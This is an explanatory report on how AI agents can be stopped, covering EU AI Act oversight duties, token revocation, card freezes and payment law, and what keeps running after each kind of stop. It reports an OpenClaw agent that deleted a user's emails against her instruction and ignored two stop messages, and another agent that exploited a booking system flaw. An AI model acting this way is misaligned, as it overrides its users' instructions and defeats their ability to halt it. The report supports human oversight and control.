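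Under Article 14(3), the system provider can build oversight measures into the system before selling it, "when technically feasible", identify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. For example, the software company might build a button that halts the agent program and tell the hotel chain to have a recruiter check each batch of rejections before it goes out.

Article 14(4) lists what the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to do:

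- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- stay aware that people tend to trust a machine's output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The last two abilities work best together because stopping the system prevents further rejections, but the recruiter also needs to be able to reverse those already sent.

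Everything on the list applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", which weakens it. The words "similar procedure" also leave open where the halt happens. The software company could halt the program, cut its connection to the email service or block its requests to the model. The article doesn't require any particular one of these, and it sets no time limit.

Article 14 is firmer about who must be able to use the stop. The system must reach the deployer in a form that lets the assigned overseers interrupt it. If a recruiter can stop the agent only by calling the software company's support line and waiting, the company probably hasn't complied. So if the Act gives the stop button to anyone, it gives it to the people the deployer chooses as overseers.

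For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. This rule doesn't apply to hiring, where one recruiter could oversee thousands of applications.

### Which agents are high-risk

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product that needs an independent safety assessment under certain EU laws, as some medical devices do, or a safety component of such a product. Or its intended use can be listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

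Being an agent isn't one of the Act's criteria for high risk. A program that only ranks CVs can be high-risk, while an agent that runs for days with access to a bank account may not be. This makes sense for a law concerned with discrimination and physical safety, but it's an odd way to decide which systems need a stop button, because the need for one surely depends more on what a system can do unsupervised.

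A general-purpose agent is harder to classify because its intended purpose depends on how the provider describes it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding such uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertisements show the agent sorting CVs.

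Read literally, this would cover many of the agents that companies advertise for general office work. But a provider can avoid it by excluding hiring, credit scoring and the other high-risk uses in all its materials, which loses it little business if few of its customers want those uses. Many general-purpose agents will therefore probably stay outside Article 14, at least until a customer uses one on job applications.

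The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The final version of the guidelines was due by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

The software company couldn't avoid the high-risk rules by selling its agent in pieces. According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft requires a provider to assess such a system as a whole, including an agent that works through linked actions. A CV reader, a ranking tool and a mailing tool that together screen applicants would count as one high-risk system. A part may be excluded only if it is separable, does purely procedural or preparatory work, and doesn't contribute to the high-risk purpose.

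There are also exemptions for whole systems. Slaughter and May, another law firm, lists the four in Article 6(3), for systems that pose no significant risk because they only:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of something a person has already done;
- detect patterns in decisions without replacing human assessment;
- do preparatory work.

An agent that converted every CV to the same format might qualify for an exemption. The hotel chain's agent almost certainly wouldn't, because the exemptions never apply to a system that profiles people, and ranking applicants by how well they're likely to do the job is profiling.

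Having a manager approve the agent's choices would not avoid the high-risk classification either. Angene (2026) points out in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a hiring tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, even when a human makes it.

### Who has to do what

| Party | In the hiring example | Duty or power | Provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| System provider | Software company | Build or specify the stop, document it, and correct or disable a system that breaks the rules | Articles 13, 14, 16 and 20; Annex IV |
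| Deployer | Hotel chain | Appoint competent overseers, monitor the agent, and suspend its use if there may be a risk | Article 26 |
| Supplier of the model | Model provider | Agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the system provider needs | Article 25(4) |
| Market surveillance authority | National regulator | Order corrective action, withdrawal or recall | Articles 79 and 82 |
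| Affected person | Applicant | Ask for an explanation, or complain | Articles 85 and 86 |

Article 16 makes the **system provider**, here the software company, responsible for meeting Article 14. The company must describe the oversight measures in the instructions it gives the hotel chain, and assess them in the technical file that Annex IV requires. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* also lists a duty of corrective action, which requires the company to immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall its agent if it has reason to think the agent breaks the rules. A company that runs its product from its own servers can disable it for every customer at once, so it has both the duty to act and the means to do so.

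Article 26 of the Act requires the **deployer**, here the hotel chain, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. Article 14 gives the recruiter the ability to stop the system, and Article 26(2) should give her the authority to use it. If she has a stop button but needs a regional manager's permission to press it, the chain has probably broken the rule.

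The chain must also suspend its use of the agent if it has "reason to consider" that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. This threshold is usefully low, since the chain doesn't need proof. It must also tell the software company (or the distributor) and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products already on sale.

The duty to suspend is drafted a little carelessly. It covers risks that arise when the deployer follows the instructions, although a hotel chain that ignores them may well create a worse risk. That would breach the separate duty to follow the instructions, but that duty does not require the chain to suspend the agent. The Act also places the words "without undue delay" next to the duty to inform, not the duty to suspend. A court would be unlikely to excuse a slow suspension on that ground, but a clear deadline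 would have been better.

### When the provider doesn't run the model

*Article 25* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines the provider by whose name the system carries, not by who runs the model. A software company that supplies an agent to a hotel chain under its own name must therefore give the chain a working way to stop it, even if all the agent's decisions come from another company's servers.

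A business can also become the provider without meaning to. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a business becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a substantial modification to one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

Suppose the hotel chain never buys the specialist product. Instead, one of its managers tells a general-purpose office agent to screen applicants for a new hotel, although the agent's maker has properly excluded hiring from its intended uses. The chain has changed the agent's purpose and is now the provider of a high-risk system, though the manager may not realise this. The chain has to supply the stop button, write the technical documentation and carry out the conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements).

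Under the amended Article 25(2), the agent's original maker must normally help the new provider by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving technical access for testing. This duty does not apply if the maker has clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

The same exclusion keeps a general-purpose agent out of the high-risk category and frees its maker from helping a customer who ignores the exclusion. That is fair to the maker, who ruled out that use, but it leaves the duty to build a stop with a hotel chain that may employ no software engineers. The chain can at least halt the agent program if it runs the program itself, but if the maker hosts the agent, the chain has only whatever interrupt command came with the service.

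The software company is in a better position, because Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added AI models to the supplies this covers. It also introduced fines for breaking Article 25(2) or 25(4) of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller firms.

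The agreement doesn't have to mention a stop button. A sensible agreement for the hiring agent might include a separate API key for each hotel chain, an interrupt command if the model provider hosts the program, and notice before the model changes. The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, may publish voluntary standard contract terms, which would help a small software company that otherwise has to accept whatever the model provider offers.

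*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles the Act defines. Even this simple agent could depend on a cloud company, an email service and a job board as well as the model provider. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

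### Two hundred rejections

Suppose the software company launches its agent in January 2028, after the rules start to apply. In March a recruiter at the hotel chain notices that the agent has rejected nearly everyone over fifty. It has sent 200 rejections so far and has another 300 to go. If everybody does what the Act requires, this is roughly what should happen:

1. The recruiter presses stop. She doesn't need permission from the software company or her own manager.
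2. She reverses the 200 rejections, as far as she still can, and someone at the chain reads those applications again.
3. The hotel chain suspends the agent at all its hotels. It informs the software company and the market surveillance authority.
4. The software company investigates. If the agent breaks the rules, the company has to fix or disable it for its other customers too.
5. The authority evaluates the agent and, if necessary, orders corrective action.

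Article 14 doesn't require the model provider to stop anything, though the model provider may have to help the software company under their agreement. It could also cut off the software company's access under its terms of business, which would halt the agent at every hotel chain that uses it.

AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, would prefer the recruiter to step in earlier. Its guide to human oversight generally recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system before it takes effect, because some harms are hard to reverse. In one of its examples, a system proposes amounts of public aid for families, and an official has to confirm each amount. By the same logic, a recruiter would approve every rejection. This would have made the 200 applicants safer, but it might have made the agent less useful to the hotel chain.

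AESIA also suggests testing the overseers by having the system make deliberate errors in a test environment and checking whether people catch them. The software company could have the agent reject an obviously qualified applicant and see whether the recruiter objects. This seems worth doing, because a recruiter who approves everything won't use a stop button.

### What the authorities can order

The Act does not give public officials access to the built-in stop. If a market surveillance authority finds that an AI system presents a risk and breaks the rules, Article 79 lets it order the company responsible to fix, withdraw or recall the system. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the company does too little, the authority can itself restrict or ban the system in its country. Article 82 also lets it demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but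 still presents a risk.

A withdrawal stops a system from reaching new customers, so the hotel chain's agent would keep running. A recall can include disabling a system that customers already have. For a cloud-hosted agent, this amounts to a remote shutdown, although the company has to carry it out.

The Omnibus makes the AI Office solely responsible for supervising most systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If the model provider sold a hiring agent under its own name, the AI Office would supervise that agent and a national authority would supervise the hotel chain. In the original example, a national authority would supervise both the software company and the chain.

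The AI Office can also order a recall and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover until the company complies. But the procedure was not designed for emergencies. When a national authority asks the AI Office to act against one of these systems, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. It must also notify a country's authority before it restricts, withdraws or recalls a system there.

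Since August 2026, the Commission has had a separate power over general-purpose models. Under Article 93(1)(c), it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall its model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. Using this power against the hiring agent would make little sense, because a recall would also disable every other product that runs on the same model. The power is better suited to a model that is dangerous wherever people use it.

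### Gaps

Article 14 does not entitle someone who uses an agent at home to a stop button. It describes a stop for the people who oversee the system for the deployer. The law firm Taylor Wessing quotes the Act's definition of a deployer, which excludes anyone who uses AI for "a personal non-professional activity". If the draft guidelines made a general-purpose agent high-risk, its maker would have to build a stop, and people at home would probably get the same product, but they would have no right to insist on the stop.

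The rejected applicants have no right to stop the agent. Under Article 86, an applicant seriously affected by the decision can ask the hotel chain for a clear explanation of the part the agent played. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the Act can complain to the authority. These rights may help after a rejection, and enough complaints could lead to a recall, but the agent can keep working in the meantime.

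The Act doesn't define a safe state. When the recruiter presses stop, 300 applicants are still waiting for an answer. The agent could pass their applications to a human or leave them waiting, which is harmless for a day but not for a month if the hotel fills the jobs in the meantime. AESIA's example of an insulin pump is more worrying, because a patient who suddenly stops getting insulin isn't safe. AESIA wants every high-risk system to have a mechanism for immediate deactivation and a plan to keep the underlying service going, but it doesn't explain what condition the pump should be in after someone switches it off.

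The rules on restarting are just as sparse. Article 26 requires the hotel chain to suspend the agent but doesn't specify when the chain may restart it or who decides. Unless an authority has stepped in, the chain can presumably resume as soon as it no longer sees a reason for concern. During the summer hiring season, pressure to fill jobs might lead it to decide this quickly.

### How much the article achieves

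AESIA interprets Article 14 broadly. Its guide requires a way to deactivate the system immediately, whatever its level of autonomy, and says the provider's manuals should explain how the deployer can do this. Article 14 doesn't use the word "immediately", and it requires a stop only as appropriate and proportionate. Because the guide isn't binding, a provider with a slower stop could argue that it had complied with the article.

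Perez is much more critical, arguing that the requirement leaves the hard questions open: who may stop a system and when, what a safe state is, what to do if the system resists, and who is accountable if nobody acts in time. This seems slightly harsh on the questions of who and when, because Articles 14 and 26 together give the stop to overseers whom the deployer appoints, and Article 26(5) specifies when the deployer must suspend use. Perez is right about the rest. Article 14 does not cover, for example, an agent that works around its own stop button.

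Legal scholars have done little to fill the gap. Perez reviewed about 130 sources, including studies of Article 14 by Melanie Fink and Lena Enqvist, and concluded that research on human oversight mostly examines the roles people play in automated decisions. This research doesn't treat the stop as something the law has to design.

A European standard could settle some of these questions. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised, can presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. The standard for logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still in development when AESIA revised its guide in December 2025. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 14, 25 and 26. If the standard or the guidelines defined a safe state for common kinds of agent, that would improve Article 14 more than the July amendments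 did. The amendments mention "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the organisations that assess high-risk systems, but add no rule on stopping agents.

### The new dates

The high-risk rules were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them partly because the standards and the national authorities weren't ready. It came into force on 27 July, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, with less than a week to spare. The rules now apply from:

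- 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

The delay covers Articles 14, 25 and 26 but not the authorities' powers under Article 79. Until the high-risk rules apply, however, the authorities will have few rules to enforce on hiring agents.

Older systems are also exempt. If the software company launches its agent before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to the agent only once its design changes significantly. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the same interpretation of the amended text. The exemption covers deployers as well as providers, so the hotel chain wouldn't have to appoint an overseer either. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

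This gives the software company a reason to launch early and then change as little as possible. But when the model provider retires the model, the software company has to switch to another, which may rank applicants quite differently. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether replacing the model counts as a significant change to the design. If it does, the exemption will end when the company switches models. Otherwise, a hiring agent launched in November 2027 could still be running years later on a model that didn't exist at its launch, with no legal duty on anyone to give it a stop button.

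## Whether a user can halt an agent without the provider

Article 14 gives people who use an agent at home no right to a stop button, and some products have no documented one. Where there is a button, the user can't press it if the page it's on won't load. She may still be able to halt the agent without the provider, because it needs a computer to run on and accounts to act in, and she may control some of these.

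A user may be unable to halt an agent when the model provider's website and app are down and nobody answers its support line. This is of little concern if the model is down too, because the agent soon stops without the model's responses. If the model still works, however, the agent can keep running while the user can't reach the controls. The same can happen without an outage if she has lost access to her account or the product never had a stop button.

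A user who runs the agent program on her own computer has almost everything she needs to halt the agent. She can end the program or cut its connection without the provider's help.

If a business runs the program, a provider outage makes little difference to the baker, since she never had any controls with the provider. The accounting firm can still shut down its own server. The bigger problem for her is the firm closing for the weekend, because she can't reach its server herself. She can still call her bank, and the agent can't pay her suppliers without it.

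If the provider runs the agent, the user can't reach the program or the machine it runs on. She can only lock the agent out of the accounts it uses, such as her email, files and payment card. The agent keeps running, and she has to remember every account it can access.

A user can lock an agent out only if it acts in her accounts. If an airline's agent rebooks her flight through the airline's own system, she has no credential to revoke.

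### The OpenClaw case

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent kept deleting the email of Summer Yue, a director at Meta. The agent was running on her own computer, a Mac mini. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete from her inbox, but to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

Her real inbox was much bigger. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* gives her explanation of what went wrong. The emails filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so the program compressed the earlier conversation to make room. The compressed version left out her instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting emails.

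According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, Yue, the director, twice told OpenClaw to stop, using different words each time. She then ran to the Mac mini and ended all the agent's processes there.

The accounts of the case go back to Yue's own posts, but they disagree about what the agent deleted. Ahmed's *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026) quotes a professor who told an industry conference that the agent had deleted the entire inbox. Windows Central reports hundreds of emails, consistent with Wang and colleagues' figure of more than 200. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. Hundreds is probably right, since Yue described watching the emails being deleted.

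Yue ran this agent herself. She controlled the program, the computer and the access to her email, and she ended the run without help from any company. None of these reports names the model her agent used. OpenClaw can run on a provider's model, as it did for an Australian whose agent exploited a flaw in a gym's booking software. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the Australian's agent used Anthropic's Claude.

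The case also shows a weakness of user-run agents. Yue's phone could only send messages to the Mac mini, so until she got to the computer she had little more control than the user of a provider-run agent.

According to Tom's Hardware, readers later told her that OpenClaw is programmed to halt on a plain "stop". If they're right, that word might have worked where her longer messages didn't, but it's poor design to require someone in a panic to know the exact wording. She could also have set up another way to reach the machine, such as a remote login or a router app that can disconnect a single device.

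If OpenClaw was using a token from Google to read her Gmail, she could also have withdrawn the program's access without any preparation by opening her Google account in the phone's browser.

### At the user's own computer

For someone who can reach the computer, this order makes sense:

1. Disconnect it from the internet by unplugging the cable or turning off the Wi-Fi. The program can no longer reach a cloud model or any online account.
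2. End the program. If closing its window isn't enough, Activity Monitor on a Mac or Task Manager on Windows can end it.
3. Look for parts that run in the background, because the operating system may restart these by itself.
4. Reconnect only after removing the program or turning off its automatic start.

Disconnecting takes a few seconds, while finding the right process can take minutes, so it's worth doing first.

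Browsers and operating systems also have narrower controls. If the agent works through a browser extension, the user can turn off the extension in the browser's settings. Quitting the browser is quicker but cruder. On a Mac, the user can open the privacy settings and remove a program's permission to control the computer, which stops it from clicking and typing in other programs.

These controls suit an agent that works by clicking. Claude Code runs commands in a terminal and doesn't need that permission, so it could keep editing files even after someone switched off every program on the list.

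### When the agent acts from somewhere else

Whether any of these controls works depends mostly on which computer sends the agent's clicks. Perplexity's Comet clicks in a browser on the user's computer, and that browser holds the session cookie, a small piece of data that keeps the user logged in to a shop. If the user quits the browser or turns off the Wi-Fi, the agent's next click never reaches the shop.

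ChatGPT Agent's browser runs on OpenAI's machines. If a user logs in to a shop through that browser, it gets its own session cookie, so the agent's order might still go through even if she shuts down her laptop.

Logging out on the laptop may not help either, because the two browsers hold separate cookies. She has to get the shop to end the other session.

Some provider-run agents access a user's email or files with a token stored in the provider's vault. Switching off the user's laptop doesn't affect that token, but the user can revoke it at the service that issued it.

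### Removing access at the mail or file service

Google gives these steps for an app that can use someone's Gmail, Drive or other Google data:

1. Open the Google Account's linked apps page.
2. Select "Access to your Google Account", then the app.
3. Select "See details".
4. Select "Remove access", then "Confirm".

After that, the app can't access the account, and Google doesn't mention a waiting period. The user can do this on any device where she can sign in to Google. The request doesn't go through the agent program, so the program can't ignore it the way OpenClaw ignored Yue's messages.

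The same page lists two other kinds of link, and removing those won't keep the agent out of her email. Ending "Sign in with Google" only stops her from signing in to the app automatically, and deleting a "linked account" only stops Google from reaching her account on the app. A user in a hurry could easily remove the wrong link and think she had cut off the agent's access.

Google's page relies on OAuth, a common system that gives an app a token instead of the user's password. But the OAuth 2.0 specification doesn't require a service to let users withdraw access, according to the developer guide *Listing Authorizations*. Large services usually offer a page for this anyway, but a small booking site may not.

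*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes a standard way to cancel a token. The app that holds the token has to send the request, so this is little help when the app is the problem. An early draft of the standard from the IETF, an internet standards body, also described a portal where users cancel access themselves. According to the draft, the portal is the only way to limit abuse if someone loses the device that stores the token. Yue was in a similar position while she was away from her Mac mini.

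#### How soon the token stops working

Apps typically hold an access token, which opens the account and may last only an hour or so, and a refresh token, which lets the app get new access tokens. Cancelling the refresh token prevents renewal, but the current access token may keep working until it expires.

According to the guide *Revoking Access*, the length of time a cancelled token keeps working depends on how the service checks tokens. If the service looks up each token in a database, a cancelled one fails the next time the agent uses it. If the token carries all the information needed to check it, the service may accept it until it expires.

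Even when a service cancels tokens immediately, the change may reach some of its servers later than others, as Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge. Delays matter because an agent that deletes an email every second could delete 3,600 in an hour. If the user runs the agent on a nearby computer, ending the program is still quicker than cancelling its tokens.

### Changing the password and closing sessions

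If the user can't find the agent on the list of linked apps, she can change her password. For apps that can read a user's mail, this cancels both kinds of token, according to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*. It has several exceptions, though:

- App passwords, which are separate passwords for programs that can't use the normal login, keep working. The user has to delete these herself.
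- Scripts built on Google's Apps Script keep their access, even if they read email.
- A program already connected to Gmail through IMAP, an older method of reading mail, can stay connected until its access token expires, usually within an hour.
- If the user changes the password on an Android phone, the token that keeps that phone's account in sync stays valid.

App passwords seem the easiest of these to overlook for someone who runs her own agent, because she may have created one months ago to connect it. Changing the main password also disconnects her ordinary mail apps until she signs in again. That's reasonable in an emergency, but removing one app is better if she can find it.

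An agent that uses a remote browser is harder to cut off. When someone signs in to a website through Microsoft, the browser receives two session tokens, one from Microsoft and one from the website. The website's token controls access to the site, so if the user ends the Microsoft session, the browser may stay signed in to the website until that site's session expires.

Google logins may have a similar gap. In a forum post, *Google Account session persists even after revoking all active sessions*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reported that Cursor kept working after they ended every Google session. The report is unconfirmed, but this would happen if Cursor kept its own session. A user who wants to halt an agent should therefore look for a "sign out everywhere" option on each website the agent uses, as well as on the account used to log in.

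Documented delays vary a lot:

| What the user or administrator does | How soon it takes effect |
|---|---|
| Removes an app's access to a Google account | No delay given |
| Changes a Google password | On the change, for most apps that read mail |
| Revokes access to a Microsoft work account | Up to about an hour by default, while the last access token runs out |
| Does the same where the service supports Microsoft's faster checks | Near real time, but up to 15 minutes |
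| Signs out everywhere from a personal Microsoft account | Up to 24 hours |

An access token from Microsoft's login system for businesses lasts an hour by default, and an employee would normally need an administrator to cut off access. Faster checks let Microsoft tell a service to stop accepting a user's tokens before they expire. Microsoft's instructions for people who think someone else may be using their account mention a 24-hour wait, which is a long time to leave an intruder, or an agent the user wants to stop, in an account.

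*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a single request that would make a service cancel all of a user's tokens and require a new login. A security tool or login company would send the request, so a user could use it only if one of them offered her a button. The proposal was a draft in February, not a standard.

### Freezing a card or stopping a payment

Many banks let customers freeze a card in the bank's app, often within seconds. This works in all three arrangements, because the shop has to charge the card no matter where the agent is running. A freeze would have stopped OpenAI's Operator from buying the journalist's $31 eggs, if he had known about the order in time. But a freeze doesn't affect transfers from a bank account, and some banks let recurring charges through on a frozen card.

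It also helps to give the agent a card of its own, so that freezing it doesn't leave the user unable to buy lunch.

#### The United States

US law lets consumers stop some payments through their bank. Suppose a man's agent signs him up for a meal-kit subscription that takes $60 from his bank account every Friday. Under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, he can stop the payment by telling his bank at least three business days beforehand, which means by Tuesday for Friday's payment (eCFR, *§ 1005.10 Preauthorized transfers*). The bank may require written confirmation within 14 days, and his spoken order lapses if he doesn't send it.

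He can also tell the bank that the company no longer has his permission to take money. The bank must then block all future payments to the company under that authorisation, according to the official interpretation in the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.10 Preauthorized transfers*. It can't wait for the company to stop requesting them, though it too can demand written proof within 14 days. If the payments go through a debit card network and the bank can't block them itself, it can use a third party to do so.

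These rights work well against the meal-kit company but do little to stop the agent. They cover only payments that a customer has authorised in advance to recur at regular intervals, so they don't apply when an agent makes a one-off payment to a new supplier. An agent that has lost one subscription could also start another an hour later. Three business days is also a long time when software can place an order in seconds.

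Regulation E wouldn't help the baker much either, because it protects consumers' accounts and she pays her suppliers from a business account. She would have to rely on her contract with the bank.

#### The European Union

The EU's rules are broader. Under *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), usually known as PSD2, a customer can withdraw consent to a payment at any time until it becomes irrevocable. The customer can also withdraw consent to a whole series of payments, and any later payment in the series then counts as unauthorised. The bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer must report it without undue delay after learning of it, and within 13 months at the latest.

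The cut-off depends on the kind of payment:

- An ordinary transfer becomes irrevocable when the bank receives the order.
- For a direct debit or a transfer scheduled for a later date, the customer has until the end of the previous business day.
- If a payment initiation service (a company that places orders with the customer's bank for her) makes the payment, she can't revoke it once she has given that company consent to start it.

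If an agent sends transfers one at a time, the baker has almost no chance of stopping the transfer in progress, but she can withdraw the agent's permission to send more. For euro direct debits, customers can also ask for a refund within eight weeks without giving a reason.

PSD2 has a more useful rule for emergencies. Banks must let customers report at any time, free of charge, that a card or other means of payment has been lost, stolen or misused, and must block its use after the report. From then on, the customer doesn't bear the losses from its use unless she has acted fraudulently. This is the closest thing to a stop button that the law guarantees to ordinary users, and they can use it even when the accounting firm is closed.

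It's less clear whether the rule covers a card the user herself gave to the agent. PSD2 refers to loss, theft, misappropriation and unauthorised use, and a bank could argue that an agent making a bad purchase is none of these. The bank would probably still block the card if she asked, and leave any dispute over the money until later.

PSD2 lets banks and business customers like the baker agree to drop several of these protections, including the right to withdraw consent, so the baker would need to check the contract to know which ones apply. Some countries treat very small businesses as consumers, which would prevent such an agreement.

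The bank can also block a payment initiation service without waiting for the customer, but only if it has evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access. If the service is honest but its agent is faulty, the bank may not have that evidence, so the baker shouldn't count on the bank to act first.

*Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, adopted new EU payment rules on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none. According to PwC Legal, the rules will apply 21 months after they enter into force, and some provisions will apply later. PSD2's rules will therefore matter until at least the autumn of 2028.

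### Testing a product

The table shows which routes a user could try in each arrangement if the provider's own controls were out of reach.

| Route | User-run agent | Business-run agent | Provider-run agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the program or shut down its machine | Yes, from the computer or a remote login | No, but the business can | No |
| Turn off the network or a browser or system permission | Yes, if the agent depends on it | No | Only if the agent acts through the user's device |
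| Remove the app's access at the mail or file service | Yes, if it uses a linked-app token | Yes, if it uses such a token for the user's account | Yes for a linked app, no for a remote browser |
| Change the password and close sessions | Yes, but app passwords may survive | Only if it uses the user's login | Yes, though it may take up to a day |
| Freeze the card | New card purchases only | New purchases on the user's card only | New card purchases only |
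| Stop a payment or withdraw consent at the bank | Future payments, within the legal limits | The same, if the money comes from the user's account | Future payments, within the legal limits |

A user can't tell from a table whether a particular product will stop, but she can test it with a spare email account and a harmless job that leaves a clear trail. For example, she could ask the agent to save a new draft email every minute, then:

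1. Check that the drafts are appearing.
2. Stop using the product's website, app and chat, as if they were down.
3. Try one route, such as removing the app's access at Google, and write down the time.
4. Watch the drafts folder from another device until no new drafts appear.
5. Wait for at least the longest delay the service documents, then restart any computer of her own that the agent uses and see whether the drafts begin again.

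She should try each route separately, with the agent running normally before each attempt, or she won't know which one worked. The drafts folder is better evidence than the product's screen, which might show the agent as stopped while it's still saving drafts. To test an agent that shops, she could freeze its card and ask it to buy something for a dollar.

A product passes for a given route if the agent stops writing drafts within the documented time and doesn't start again until the user restores access. If it stops only when the user goes through the provider's website, the user can't stop it without the provider, even if the website's stop button works well. A company that sells agents could run the same test and publish how many minutes each route takes, so people could compare products before connecting one to their inbox.

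## What keeps running after each kind of stop

A user who runs that test learns only whether the agent has stopped saving drafts. The agent may still be running elsewhere, because each kind of stop takes effect in one place and many agents work in several places at once.

Suppose the accounting firm's agent acts on a fraudulent invoice and starts sending the baker's money to a stranger, and a clerk stops the agent. At that moment the program has sent one payment order to the bank and is waiting for a response. That order is an action in progress, an instruction issued before the stop arrives but not yet completed. The model may also have requested nineteen more payments in the same batch, which the program can send without calling the model again.

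What survives depends on where the stop happens:

| Stop | What can continue afterwards |
|---|---|
| The provider blocks the API key | The program sends the payments in its queue, and may switch to another company's model |
| The firm disables the agent's identity | The program keeps paying with the tokens it holds until they expire |
| The firm shuts down the server | The bank completes any order it has received, helper agents on other machines carry on, and a scheduler may restart the program |
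| The firm interrupts a provider-run agent | Tool calls under way may finish, and background work may continue |
| The bank refuses the credential | The agent can still email suppliers, edit the firm's books and pay from accounts at other banks |
| The user closes a window | Everything, if the program runs elsewhere |

None of these stops brings back money that has already reached the stranger.

Helper agents are probably the least visible item in the table. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* describes two ways an agent in the company's hosted service can share out its work. It can delegate to helpers, with up to 25 open at a time, or it can write a "workflow", a program that runs many agents in the background. The main agent can end its turn while the workflow continues. All these agents share one sandbox and one set of vault credentials, and a helper that the main agent defines also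 gets the same tools. Both features are on by default in the current version of the multi-agent settings, so a business could have background agents it didn't plan for.

Scheduled work is easy to forget because nothing is running when the clerk looks. If the agent starts at six every morning, ending tonight's run won't stop tomorrow's unless someone also removes the schedule. The bank will also make any payments the agent has already scheduled, even if the firm has deleted the agent by then.

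An agent may also keep working after an error message appears or the user closes the view. In Anthropic's service, a session that hits a temporary error enters a "rescheduling" state and retries automatically, according to Anthropic's *Session operations*. On a laptop, a task started from Claude Code's "agent view" keeps running after the user closes the view, according to Anthropic's guide to the feature.

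### What a cancel message achieves

Software usually passes a stop along as a message, and the receiver often has no duty to obey it.

The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a common standard for connecting agent programs to tools. In the invoice example, the agent program is the "client" and the software that submits payments to the bank is the "server". Under Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), withdrawing a request works like this:

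1. The program sends a cancellation that identifies the request. If it's connected over the web, it just closes the connection on which it was waiting for the answer.
2. The payment tool should stop working on the request. It may ignore the cancellation if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished it or can't cancel it.
3. The tool should send no response to a cancelled request.
4. The program should ignore any response that arrives anyway.

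So the receiver doesn't always have to comply, and the sender gets no word on whether it did. This is fine for a web search but awkward for a payment. The tool may have paid the stranger a moment before the cancellation arrived, and a program that follows the rules will discard the confirmation. Someone at the firm then has to check the bank account to see whether the money was sent.

The developer also has to write the tool so that it can stop. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* guide for the Ruby programming language explains that the official software development kit doesn't forcibly end a tool's code, so a long-running tool has to keep checking whether a cancellation has come in.

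The same rules could lead to a double payment. A program should set a time limit for each request and cancel any that isn't answered in time. If a payment went through but the answer didn't arrive in time, the model may treat it as failed and request it again.

Model Context Protocol has a separate procedure for slow jobs. Under its *Tasks* extension, a tool can answer a program's request with a task number and do the work later. If the program requests cancellation, the tool has to acknowledge the request but is "not obligated to actually stop the work". The program can then check the task's status, which may stay at "working" for a while and then change to "completed" instead of "cancelled". But the program doesn't have to check, and it may delete its own record of the task as soon as it sends the cancellation. A carelessly written program could therefore lose track of a payment run that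 is still going.

#### When one agent hands work to another

Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), launched in 2025, lets an agent delegate work to another company's agent. The accounting firm's agent might use it to have a currency broker's agent pay a foreign supplier.

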